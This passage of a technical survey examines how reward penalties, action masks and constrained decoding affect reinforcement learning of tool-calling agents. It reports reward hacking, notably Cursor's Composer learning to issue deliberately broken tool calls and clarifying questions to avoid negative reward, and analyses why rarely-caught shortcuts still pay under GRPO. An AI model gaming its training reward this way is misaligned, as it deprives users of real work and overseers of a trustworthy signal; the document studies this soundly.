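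Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. A mask limited the others to valid units and targets, although they could still get other parts of an action wrong. The table gives the average reward per game at the end of training, over four runs. A penalty of 0.01 did at least as well as the other penalty sizes on every map.

| Map | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask | Mask in training, removed for the test |
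|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

The penalties taught the agents to avoid invalid choices. On the 10×10 map, agents without a penalty tried to command units that weren't theirs about 103 times per game, and agents with any of the penalties never did. But the penalised agents harvested almost nothing. With a penalty of 1, the agent earned no reward even on the smallest map, which Huang and Ontañón attribute to the penalty discouraging exploration. An agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing, and it has little reason to do more if it has hardly ever found a reward.

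These agents started with randomly initialised networks and had to find valid actions by chance. A pretrained language model has already learned roughly how a JSON call is formatted, so its chance of producing a valid action is seldom as low as 0.35%. The result is most relevant to tools whose valid arguments, such as internal record numbers, are rare and hard to guess.

### How an action becomes rare where it is needed

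Training an agent to avoid an action where it is invalid can also make the agent less likely to take it where it is valid. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues call this valid action suppression in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). In their example, an agent has to walk along a corridor and then take a staircase down. The action `descend` achieves nothing in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. The network uses the same weights to calculate that score everywhere, so the score at the staircase also falls before the agent has reached it.

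The argument needs two conditions. In every state the agent visits, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one by some margin. The network's internal features at the staircase must also overlap with its features in the corridor, weighted by how strongly training pushes against the action there. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for *n* actions, then after *T* updates

$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid \text{staircase}) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

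where *K*<sub>*T*</sub> is the total amount by which those updates have lowered the score of `descend` at the staircase. Each further unit of lowering divides the upper limit on the probability by about 2.7.

The decline is exponential in *K*<sub>*T*</sub>, but not necessarily in the number of updates. Each update lowers the score in proportion to how often the agent still tries `descend` in the corridor, so later updates have less effect as the action becomes rare. An entropy bonus keeps the probability above some minimum, but it also keeps the agent trying useless actions elsewhere.

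Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The `descend` action works only on a ladder, after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of choosing `descend` when it was valid fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between roughly 50% and 100%. Craftax does not explicitly penalise invalid actions, which only waste a turn, so ordinary rewards alone can suppress a valid action.

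The final scores differed much less. After a billion steps, three network designs scored 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 without a mask, and 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 with one. In a smaller version of the game, one network did slightly worse with a mask than without it. Suppression delayed learning considerably, but the agents largely recovered once they reached enough ladders.

Removing the mask after training did far more damage. All three masked networks fell to −0.9 in Craftax, a score an agent could get by achieving nothing and losing most of its health. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict which actions were valid and used its predictions as the mask during testing. This prevented the collapse, but the best of these agents scored 43.2, slightly below the 43.9 that the same design scored when trained without any mask.

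None of these experiments used a language model. A language model's final layer also calculates every token's score from shared features, so the same kind of suppression is possible. However, the proof assumes fixed features and equal starting probabilities, whereas a pretrained model's features change during training and its starting probabilities are far from equal. A language model can also detect from its context whether a condition has been met.

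Many bad tool calls, such as those with a missing brace, are invalid in every situation, so penalising them does no harm. Penalties are riskier for calls that are valid only in some situations, such as cancelling a booking after looking it up. If early rollouts are often penalised for cancelling too soon, and few reach a permitted cancellation, the agent may learn to avoid the tool altogether. A developer could check for this by saving some conversations in which cancelling is the right next step and tracking the probability of that call during training.

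### When a shortcut is rarely caught

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give a different reason to prefer blocking. Even a large penalty may not stop an agent, because the agent can make up for it with larger rewards later. Errors in the agent's model of the world could make this worse. The drawback of blocking, they note, is that people have to understand beforehand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

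Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules while an agent runs, makes the case against finite penalties with a small counterexample. A safe action pays 0. A risky action pays *G* with probability 1 − ε, but with probability ε it breaks a rule and costs *M*. The risky action's average reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M,$$

which is negative only if *M* is greater than *G*(1 − ε)/ε.

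The same arithmetic applies to a forbidden shortcut that gives a reward of 1 and is caught 1% of the time. Suppose an agent that is caught receives the penalty instead of the reward. Out of 100 attempts, 99 succeed and earn 1 each, so the penalty for the one that is caught must exceed 99 to deter the agent. If the checker catches only 0.1% of attempts, the penalty must exceed 999. The shortcut is worthwhile under any fixed penalty if the detection rate is low enough.

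In this example, however, a finite penalty is enough if the designer knows the payoff and the detection rate. Besanson accepts that the counterexample is narrow and doesn't rule out every reward function. In practice, though, extremely large penalties make the reward signal numerically difficult to learn from.

Under standard GRPO, even an enormous penalty may fail. The figure of 99 and the earlier estimates for the compliance penalty in *ToolRLA* assume that training follows the average reward, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In a group of eight rollouts, for example, suppose four use the shortcut and four behave honestly and earn 0. About 96% of the time, none of the shortcuts is caught, so each receives an advantage of +1 and each honest rollout receives −1. When one is caught, its advantage can't fall below −2.65, and the other three shortcuts still receive about +0.4 each.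 The four shortcuts' advantages add up to +4 when none is caught and about −1.5 when one is. Because the first case is much more common, training favours the shortcut on balance, however large the penalty is.

Blocking solves this only if a program can recognise the shortcut. In Besanson's example, the violation is random but the risky action is known, so software can forbid that action. A blocker that recognises 1% of shortcuts would let the other 99% through, and the agent would still be rewarded for them. Besanson also tested blocking in a simulated purchasing task, with software that checks each action before running it. When the checks were exact, no violation of a hard rule got through. With faulty checks, the number of violations depended on how often the checks failed.

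### Keeping the limit apart from the reward

A penalty puts violations and successes on one scale, so enough success can pay for a violation. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent's states, actions and rewards, and how its actions change the state. The constrained version adds a cost *c*, such as 1 for each violation, and a limit *d* on the average total cost:

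$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr] \le d.$$

A limit of zero excludes any policy that has a chance of breaking the rule, however much reward it would earn. A limit of 0.05 allows an average of one violation per twenty rollouts, so any particular rollout could still break the rule.

A common way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty by training on the reward *r* − λ*c*. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the algorithm still learns only from the violations that the checker catches. If the checker catches 1 in 100 attempts at the shortcut, and λ starts at zero and rises by 1 with each catch, λ reaches 99 after about 9,900 attempts.

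Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, compares a penalty with a hard cap on violations. A cleaning robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four pieces of dirt. It should carry each piece to a bin, but a cheap sensor also counts a cell as clean if the robot covers the dirt with a rug or picks it up and never delivers it. With a cost of 1 for each piece covered or left undelivered, every episode satisfies

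$$\text{pieces cleared according to the sensor} = \text{pieces delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

If software caps the cost of each episode at *K*, the robot must have delivered at least the sensor's count minus *K*. A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee this. Osei trained a robot with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. In the final test, it covered nothing and delivered two pieces, but it was still carrying a third when the episode ended, which resulted in a cost of 1. A robot trained without the penalty delivered none. The difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the penalised robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for longer. The experiment used a single layout and didn't test the hard cap.

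### Masking a language model's tokens

Constrained decoding is the counterpart of action masking for language models. The developer supplies a grammar or a tool schema. Before the model generates each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones. For example, after `{"name": "`, the model can only continue with the name of a listed tool. If it writes `calculate`, it must then include that tool's `expression` argument.

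This prevents unparseable calls, schema errors and calls to unknown tools, provided that the output isn't cut off before the call is complete. It doesn't guarantee that a call makes sense, so the agent can still calculate `828 + 330` when it should subtract, or search for the Burj Khalifa's architect.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, explain how the mask can also distort the model's choices. An undistorted method would discard invalid complete outputs and rescale the model's probabilities for the rest. This is generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid outputs. A token mask checks only whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to produce one.

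Suppose a model begins a `search` call 40% of the time and always completes it correctly. It begins a `calculate` call the other 60% of the time, but 99% of those calls name the argument `formula` instead of `expression`. Valid `search` calls then have a probability of 0.4 and valid `calculate` calls only 0.006, so a method that preserved their relative probabilities would choose `search` 98.5% of the time. With the token mask, the model still begins a `calculate` call 60% of the time, and the mask then forces the correct argument name.

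Here the distortion probably helps, because the argument's name was the only mistake. It can do harm when the forced token carries meaning. In an example from Tuccio and colleagues, the model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The most likely permitted word is "real", which leads the model to write "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed "major success".

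To reduce such errors, Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to work under grammar constraints. The tasks were translating English into written sign-language glosses, classifying texts by topic and finding names in text. The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than models without this training under the same constraints. Some of this gain may have come from the models getting better at the tasks rather than from correcting the mask's distortion.

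These results also don't show whether constrained decoding harms reasoning, because none of the tasks requires a long chain of reasoning. Developers can reduce the risk by applying the grammar only inside tool calls, which leaves the written reasoning unconstrained. Even then, the mask could force the model to give an argument the wrong value.

### Using a mask during training

A developer who uses a mask during reinforcement learning has to decide whether to calculate the update from the masked or unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón tested a "naive" version that chose actions with the mask but calculated the update without it. In the example with three tools, reinforcing `calculate` this way would also lower the score of the nonexistent `wikipedia`. The naive version matched or nearly matched proper masking on the larger maps and beat it on the smallest. However, the naive agent's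 behaviour changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for proper masking.

Tuccio and colleagues deliberately make the same choice. They generate outputs under the grammar but use the model's unmasked probabilities to score them and calculate the update. Rescaling after masking can make a valid output look probable even if the model originally gave some of its tokens very low probabilities, and the unmasked probabilities preserve those low values. Their training objective also includes a KL penalty, which may limit the sharp changes seen in μRTS.

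Another option is to put the mask in the prompt. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess by listing the permitted moves and letting the model generate its answer freely. A move that is unlisted or unreadable ends the attempt with a fixed penalty. This avoids the mismatch because the model generates its answers from the same probabilities that training updates. If a group of attempts misses the best move, the software removes the moves already tried from the list and samples again. Zhang and colleagues report faster learning and better final play than strong baselines, on puzzles and in full games. A search agent's prompt could similarly list the queries it has already made, but it couldn't list every useful query the way a chess prompt can list every legal move.

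A list in the prompt doesn't block any moves. Zhang and colleagues point out that an infinite penalty would make the best policy identical to one with a hard mask. But they train with GRPO, which limits the effect of even an infinite penalty on the update, so the model may still occasionally choose a forbidden move.

A hard mask also requires certainty about what to exclude. *CAMEL* (2025), which trains agents with continuous actions such as the force of a movement, notes that strict masks suit actions known to be invalid, while prior knowledge often suggests only that an action is poor. It therefore applies its mask at random, so the agent also learns to act without it. Missing braces and unknown tool names are clear enough to block outright, but a small penalty is safer for repeated calls because it lets the agent check an inbox again when the answer depends on new messages.

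## How much do validity rules help, and how large should the penalty be?

A validity rule can make invalid calls much rarer without helping the agent solve more tasks. Invalid calls fall clearly in most experiments that measure them. Accuracy gains are smaller and less consistent, and they depend on what else the agent is rewarded for.

### The same rule added to three rewards

*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to use tools with guidance from a larger teacher model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The teacher first solved mathematics problems with twelve arithmetic tools, such as `add` and `sqrt`, and the researchers kept about 1,270 of its successful solutions. The small models then practised on the same problems with GRPO. The full reward gives 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.3 for using the same set of tools as the teacher, and 0.1 if every call runs without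 an error. GRPO only compares rollouts with each other, so withholding the 0.1 bonus when a call fails has the same effect as deducting 0.1.

Choi and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with different combinations of the parts to see what each contributes. The rate of invalid calls quickly fell to nearly zero in every run with the validity bonus, but stayed unstable throughout training in the plotted runs without it.

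The next table gives the scores with and without the bonus. The mathematics score is an average over six problem sets. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The search questions each require several facts, and the model answers them with a Wikipedia search tool it never used in training.

| Rest of the reward | Mathematics | BFCL | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 25.94 → 26.71 | 30.71 → 30.58 | 18.22 → 8.61 |
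| Correct answer, exact copy of the teacher's calls | 26.37 → 26.82 | 29.92 → 30.47 | 15.61 → 18.19 |
| Correct answer, same set of tools as the teacher | 26.97 → 27.95 | 30.18 → 31.52 | 18.62 → 21.08 |

The bonus came with small gains everywhere when the reward also encouraged the model to follow the teacher. But when the reward was otherwise based only on the answer, the score on search questions fell by more than half, to below the 14.05 that the model scored before any training.

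The likely cause is that the rule, as written, only requires every call in a rollout to run without an error, so a rollout with no calls also earns the bonus. If nothing else in the reward favours tools, the safest way to earn the bonus is to stop calling them. This does little harm in mathematics, where the model can often do the arithmetic itself, but a model that doesn't search has to answer factual questions from memory.

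This can't be the whole explanation, because the model drifted away from tools in both answer-only runs, and the one without the bonus still scored 18.22. Choi and colleagues trained each version in these comparisons only once, so an unlucky run may account for some of the fall. Still, a model can have an invalid-call rate near zero either because it has learned to write correct calls or because it hardly makes any.

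### Copying a teacher exactly or loosely

The middle row of the table uses a much stricter reward, which requires the same tools, arguments and order as the teacher's solution. In the tower task, an agent that looked up the Eiffel Tower before the Burj Khalifa would get no credit for its calls if the teacher had searched in the opposite order. The looser reward in the last row checks only that the agent used the same distinct tools as the teacher, and ignores order, arguments and the number of calls.

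In the main experiments, which cover four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the full reward with loose matching beat strict matching by 2.0 to 2.9 points in mathematics, 0.8 to 2.0 on search questions and only 0.3 to 0.9 on BFCL. These comparisons gave loose matching an advantage, because its reward included the validity bonus and the strict one didn't. In the fairer comparison in the table above, where both rewards included the bonus, loose matching led by 1.1 points in mathematics and on BFCL, and by 2.9 on search questions.

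With strict matching, invalid calls also kept accumulating during training, while the looser version produced far fewer. On unfamiliar tools, the strictly trained model repeated calls more than the one trained only on answers. Choi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow a fixed sequence handles failed calls poorly in a new setting.

The strict reward is based on *ToolRL* but leaves out its partial credit, so the model earns nothing for its calls unless the whole sequence matches the reference. The result is therefore evidence against rewarding only exact matches, and weaker evidence about rewards that give partial credit.

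Choi and colleagues also tried four other ways of comparing tools. One kept the order but ignored the arguments, another counted how often the model used each tool, and the other two used F1 and recall over the set of tools. All four kept invalid calls low and scored within a point of the chosen version in mathematics, with F1 the closest. Recall did not lead to the endless calls seen in the chemistry experiment of Dariani and colleagues, probably because an agent that never answered would lose the 0.7 that Choi and colleagues gave for a correct answer.

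### Multiplied scores and graded penalties

Liu compared *ToolRLA* with a version that adds the three correctness scores instead of multiplying them. Both versions used Qwen3-14B, and Liu tested them on 500 queries from financial advisers.

| Reward | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, only worked examples | 38% | 68% |
| Success or failure only | 21% | 82% |
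| Four parts, correctness scores added | 22% | 80% |
| Four parts, correctness scores multiplied | 15% | 88% |

Multiplying the parts of the reward instead of adding them reduced errors by seven percentage points and raised completion by eight. An eight-point difference on 500 queries is about 3.5 standard errors, so the choice of test queries probably doesn't explain it. Differences between training runs might explain it, but Liu reports a single figure for each version, so we can't rule that out. Adding the parts did no better than rewarding success alone, so splitting the reward into parts was not enough by itself.

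Liu attributes the gain to a wrong tool cancelling the whole correctness score, but multiplying also changes how much correctness counts. Suppose a rollout invents no tools, calls half of the required ones and gets half of its arguments right. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.25, which is 0.75 short of a perfect score. Averaging them, if that is what the added version does, gives 0.67, which is 0.33 short. Multiplying therefore more than doubles the penalty for these mistakes relative to the format and efficiency parts. Testing the added version with a larger weight on correctness would show how much of the gain comes from this larger penalty.

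Designers can also set different penalties for different errors. *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to check scientific claims against tables, charts and figures. The tools return a row or column of a table, transcribe a chart or enlarge part of a figure. After weighting, the penalty is 0.02 for the first malformed request and 0.03 for the first call that fails when run. Repeated errors carry smaller penalties, and the total penalty can't exceed 0.15, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

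With everything else equal, this graded penalty gave smoother training curves than a sparse one that distinguished less between failures. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of more stable learning. But a penalty that changes in small steps tends to produce a smoother reward curve even if learning is no more stable, and they report neither accuracy nor an invalid-call rate for the sparse version. The comparison therefore doesn't show that grading helps the agent.

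Their test of a rule against excess calls is more informative. The rule reduces a rollout's reward if the rollout makes more or fewer calls than the correct rollout with the fewest calls in its group. When they removed only this rule from the reward, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 made 1.05 calls per question instead of 0.74. Its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 77.0% on one benchmark and from 78.6% to 73.5% on another. Its responses also doubled in length, so the rule may have helped by shortening the model's reasoning as well as by removing calls.

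### Two penalties for code that fails

Two papers from 2025 reached different conclusions about penalising code that doesn't run. Both tested the penalty on models with 1.5 billion parameters that solve mathematics problems with Python.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response containing code that could not run. Accuracy did not improve. They suspected that the model had begun to write overly simple code to avoid errors, which would make it worse at solving the problems. They report no measurement of how simple the code was, so this explanation remains a guess.

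Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRT*, penalized a response only when all its code failed. With a penalty weight of 0.1, one model's best score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 37.9% to 43.1%. The best score of a second model, trained on different worked examples, rose from 38.3% to 41.0%. A weight of 0.5 lowered performance, which they attribute to the penalty discouraging the model from experimenting with code.

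The penalty of 0.5 is more severe in *CoRT* than in *ToRL*. In *ToRL*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the penalty is a quarter of the gap between them. In *CoRT*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the penalty is half of the gap. Since GRPO discards the absolute scale of rewards, this fraction is a better measure of the penalty's size than its raw value. The table also includes the two weights that Choi and colleagues tried for their validity bonus.

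| Experiment | When the penalty applies | Share of the right–wrong gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoRT*, weight 0.1 | All code fails | 10% | +5.2 and +2.7 points on AIME |
| *MENTOR*, weight 0.1 | Any call fails | 14% | +1.0 point in mathematics |
| *ToRL* | Response contains code that can't run | 25% | No gain |
| *MENTOR*, weight 0.3 | Any call fails | 43% | +0.5 points in mathematics |
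| *CoRT*, weight 0.5 | All code fails | 50% | Loss |

The size of the penalty could explain the disagreement. The penalty in *ToRL* is between the size that helped in *CoRT* and the size that did harm. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and one of the correct ones is penalized. That rollout's advantage is 0.89 if the penalty is 10% of the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers, 0.70 at 25%, and 0.30 at 50%, so the largest penalty removes most of the encouragement for a correct answer.

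How often a penalty applies also matters. By default, *ToRL* lets a response run code only once, so a single error triggers the penalty. *CoRT* allows several runs and penalises a response only if all of them fail. If each run failed independently 30% of the time, a response with one run would be penalised 30% of the time and a response with three runs 2.7% of the time. The average penalty would be 7.5% of the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect answers in *ToRL*, and 1.35% in *CoRT*, even at the harmful weight of 0.5. By this measure, the *CoRT* penalty that did harm was lighter than the *ToRL* penalty that made no difference. Errors within a response tend to occur together, however, which would bring the two figures closer.

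The models also started from different points. *ToRL* began with a model that had no training on worked examples, and it could avoid the penalty by writing no code. *CoRT* first taught its models to combine code with reasoning. *ToRL* scored one answer per problem, so each of the 30 AIME problems was worth 3.3 points, and a gain as small as those in *CoRT* would be hard to see. *CoRT* averaged the scores of 16 answers per problem, which reduces the noise, but it compared the highest score that each run reached, which may partly reflect luck.

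The difference in penalty size is therefore a possible explanation, but these experiments can't establish it. Testing this would require training the same starting model with several penalty sizes under each of the two triggers.

The size of the penalty may also matter in fewer groups than the table suggests. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to call tools. For up to 80% of the prompts, every rollout in the group earned the same reward. Under GRPO, the size of a penalty makes no difference in such groups. This could explain why a weight of 0.1 was enough to remove nearly all invalid calls in *MENTOR*. A larger penalty mainly changes groups with both right and wrong answers, where it competes with the reward for solving the task.

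### Fewer invalid calls or more solved tasks

Few of these studies measured both outcomes for the change they tested.

| Comparison | Invalid or failed calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| *MENTOR*: validity bonus added | Near zero with it, unstable without it | Higher in seven of nine comparisons, with one large fall |
| *ToolRLA*: scores multiplied instead of added | 15% instead of 22% | 88% instead of 80% |
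| *ToolSciVer*: graded instead of sparse penalty | Not reported | Not reported |
| *ToRL*: penalty for failed code | Not reported for this comparison | No gain |
| *CoRT*: penalty when all code fails | Not given in the main comparison | Higher at weight 0.1, lower at 0.5 |

Liu does not define the tool-error rate precisely, so it may include calls that run but use the wrong tool. The validity-bonus comparison in *MENTOR* is therefore the only one in the table that clearly measures how one validity rule affects both outcomes.

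Invalid calls probably don't cause all the failures that occur with them. Before training, a small model in *MENTOR* had an invalid-call rate of 31.6%. Its accuracy was 73.2% without an invalid call and 43.4% with one. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to invalid calls, but hard problems probably cause both more invalid calls and more wrong answers. If 31.6% is the share of attempts with an invalid call, and those calls caused the whole difference, eliminating them would raise accuracy by about nine points. The validity bonus added at most one point in mathematics, though in a different model and on different problems.

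The teacher's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points when it made an invalid call, presumably because it recovered from the error. A rule that helps a small model may therefore do little for a large model's accuracy. The largest model in these tests of validity rules has 14 billion parameters.

Accuracy can also rise while calls keep failing. Zhou and colleagues compared their trained 4-billion-parameter model with the same model given the tools but no training. On figures with several panels, the share of successful calls barely changed, from 48.9% to 50.8%. These percentages match 22 of 45 calls and 33 of 65, so the samples were probably small. Yet giving the untrained model tools lowered its accuracy by one point, while the trained model scored seven points higher than the untrained model without tools.

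Part of that improvement came from better reasoning about evidence. When Zhou and colleagues gave both models the relevant evidence as text and removed the images and tools, the trained model judged 71.7% of claims correctly and the untrained one 60.3%. A rise in accuracy after training with a validity penalty therefore can't be credited entirely to better tool calls.

Once a model's calls are mostly valid, its other mistakes matter more. Liu examined 200 failures of the finished *ToolRLA* assistant and found that 39% were wrong argument values, 26% missing calls, 21% incomplete answers and 9% invented tool names. A format check can find some of the wrong arguments, such as misformatted dates, but it can't detect a well-formed number for the wrong client.

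In one example from *MENTOR*, an untrained model had to work out 3 − √√16. It got the right answer, 1, in three calls. It then made two more calls to check its work, swapping the numbers in a subtraction and losing a minus sign in an addition. All five calls ran and would have earned the validity bonus, but the model gave the result of the last one, 5, as its answer.

The small gains in these tables are also meaningful only if they exceed the noise. Liu, Qian and colleagues tested five models with ten random seeds each and found that scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL varied by up to about three points with no change to the model. Changing how the software formatted the conversation history shifted scores by six to eight points. For one model, adding a few instructions to the prompt helped about as much as reinforcement learning, or more. A paper that keeps the format and prompt fixed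 can still compare two rewards, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. These figures also leave out the variation between training runs of the same model.

Two sets of results in *MENTOR* give some idea of how much scores vary overall. In the main results for Qwen2.5-7B, strict matching beats the answer-only reward on BFCL (33.15 to 32.94) and on search questions (19.10 to 18.89). In the separate runs that tested parts of the reward, it loses on both (29.92 to 30.71 and 15.61 to 18.22). The full reward scores 33.52 on BFCL in one set and 31.52 in the other, a larger difference than the 1.34 points that the validity bonus appears to add.

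The evidence for the full reward is stronger. Choi and colleagues compared it with the answer-only reward under GRPO and two variants, GDPO and DAPO. The full reward did better in all nine comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.0 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.2 points on search questions. It also did better with two Llama models. But these runs added the validity bonus and the teacher's guidance together, so we can't tell from them how much the bonus alone contributed.

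## Should failed attempts be punished, discarded or filtered?

A penalty for invalid calls can work only if the rollouts that contain them stay in the training data. Developers sometimes discard these rollouts because a call that never ran is poor evidence of whether the model can do the task. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, discarded such rollouts while training its coding model, Composer, on live use. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

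*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. After the model learned to exploit this, Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures.

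Jackson and colleagues write that the model broke these calls deliberately, but training could produce the same behaviour without any intention, by making broken calls more likely wherever honest attempts usually fail. Their post gives no figures for how common the broken calls became.

Cursor also describes a subtler case. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits to users' code, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A quirk in the reward kept this incentive in place however rarely the model edited. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. The remedy for broken calls would not have worked in this case, because a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request.

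### Why a discarded attempt pays

In both cases, the model could avoid the risk of a negative reward by doing something that earned zero reward. The following explanation of the mechanism is an inference, not a finding from Cursor, which doesn't explain in its post how the training compares rewards.

Suppose an honest attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p* and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let *q* be the probability that the model makes a broken call instead. To calculate advantages, training subtracts a baseline *b*, such as the average reward over all requests. An honest attempt then has an average advantage of *p* − *b*, while a discarded attempt contributes zero to the update. The idealised model of Hu and colleagues, applied to this choice, gives

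$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(b-p).$$

Broken calls become more common on requests that succeed less often than average. If the average success rate is 70%, they increase on requests with a 30% chance of success and decrease on requests with a 90% chance. This matches the pattern at Cursor. A baseline shared across requests is plausible for live use because a user normally sends a request once, leaving no other attempts at it to compare.

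If broken calls count as failures, each has an advantage of −*b*, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -q(1-q)\,p.$$

The baseline has dropped out. Broken calls now become rarer on any request that the model has some chance of completing.

GRPO uses the mean reward for attempts at the same task as its baseline. If discarded attempts don't count towards that mean, the remaining attempts have an average advantage of zero, the same as a discarded attempt. The model therefore seems to have no incentive to make invalid calls, unless it can tell partway through that an attempt is going badly.

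In a hypothetical task, half of the attempts start well and then succeed 80% of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed 20% of the time. After a bad start, the model can carry on or break off with an invalid call. The table gives the average advantage of each choice before division by the standard deviation. "Early" means the model hardly ever breaks off, and "late" means it does so after almost every bad start.

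| Treatment of broken-off attempts | Carry on, early | Break off, early | Carry on, late | Break off, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the mean and the update | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Counted as 0 in the mean, left out of the update | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Counted as failures in both | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

If broken-off attempts are discarded, breaking off becomes more advantageous the more often the model does it. The success rate among completed attempts rises from 50% to 80%, but the success rate across all attempts falls from 50% to 40%. Including broken-off attempts in the mean weakens the incentive to break off but doesn't remove it. If they count as failures, carrying on is the better choice however often the model breaks off.

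The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the same three treatments, though for answers that ran past a length limit, in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without tools. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 40% of answers were cut off at the start of a similar run. The report splits the accuracy on each problem into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers finished} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}.$$

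When training excluded cut-off answers from both the mean and the update, accuracy on finished answers rose, as intended. But the share of cut-off answers also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, which the report calls a form of reward hacking. Keeping cut-off answers in the mean gave intermediate results, and treating them as failures sharply reduced their number. All three outcomes agree with the table, but they don't show that the model was escaping from bad starts. Longer reasoning could also improve the answers that finish while pushing more of the others past the limit.

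Punishing cut-off answers caused a sharp but temporary drop in accuracy on finished answers during the first 100 steps, so the model initially gained by writing less rather than by reasoning better. But all three versions were equally accurate when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens. In the main training run, which punished cut-off answers, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy at the 32,000-token limit stayed about the same.

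### Why discard anything?

Some failed attempts damage training if they stay in the update. *SimpleTIR* traces this damage to void turns, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. A void turn might contain half a program or repeated text, or end early because the model happened to generate the end-of-turn token.

The proposed cause is feedback from the tool. An interpreter's output can differ from the model's training text, and after reading it the model becomes more likely to choose improbable tokens. Those tokens become part of the context for the next turn, so the effect builds up. In one example, the model wrote with high confidence in the first turn, included some improbable passages in the second and third, and produced nonsense in the fourth.

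Improbable tokens can cause very large updates. For a token *c* with advantage *A*, the size of its contribution, measured on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, is proportional to

$$\rho\,|A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2},$$

as long as the clipping in GRPO doesn't switch the update off. Here *P* is the current probability of each possible token, and ρ is the current probability of *c* divided by its probability when the model generated it. If there are only two possible tokens, the square root is about 0.07 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and about 1.34 for one with a probability of 0.05. The ratio ρ can matter even more. A token that had a probability of 1 in 100,000 and now has 1 in 1,000 gives a ratio of 100. GRPO's clipping limits the effect of a high ratio when the advantage is positive but not when it is negative, so failed rollouts are the dangerous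 ones.

All the turns in a rollout share one advantage, so a failure at the end also penalizes the sound turns before it. The model may learn to answer in a single turn, since attempts usually fail in later turns.

*SimpleTIR* therefore excludes a whole rollout from the update if any turn is void. The next table compares this with four alternatives, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B without worked examples. Some runs were unstable, so each figure is the best score within 1,000 updates.

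| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |
| Keep every rollout | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Leave out the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Leave out the tokens with the highest ratio ρ | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |

Keeping every rollout did slightly worse on AIME than a model trained without tools, which scored 22.1%. Stopping at the void turn prevents the nonsense that would follow it, but training on the failed rollout still makes the good turns at its start less likely. Leaving out only the improbable tokens has the same problem. Some of *SimpleTIR*'s lead of more than 24 points may come from a longer schedule, but the gap is too large to dismiss, even though the main run was allowed longer responses and more turns once its response length levelled off.

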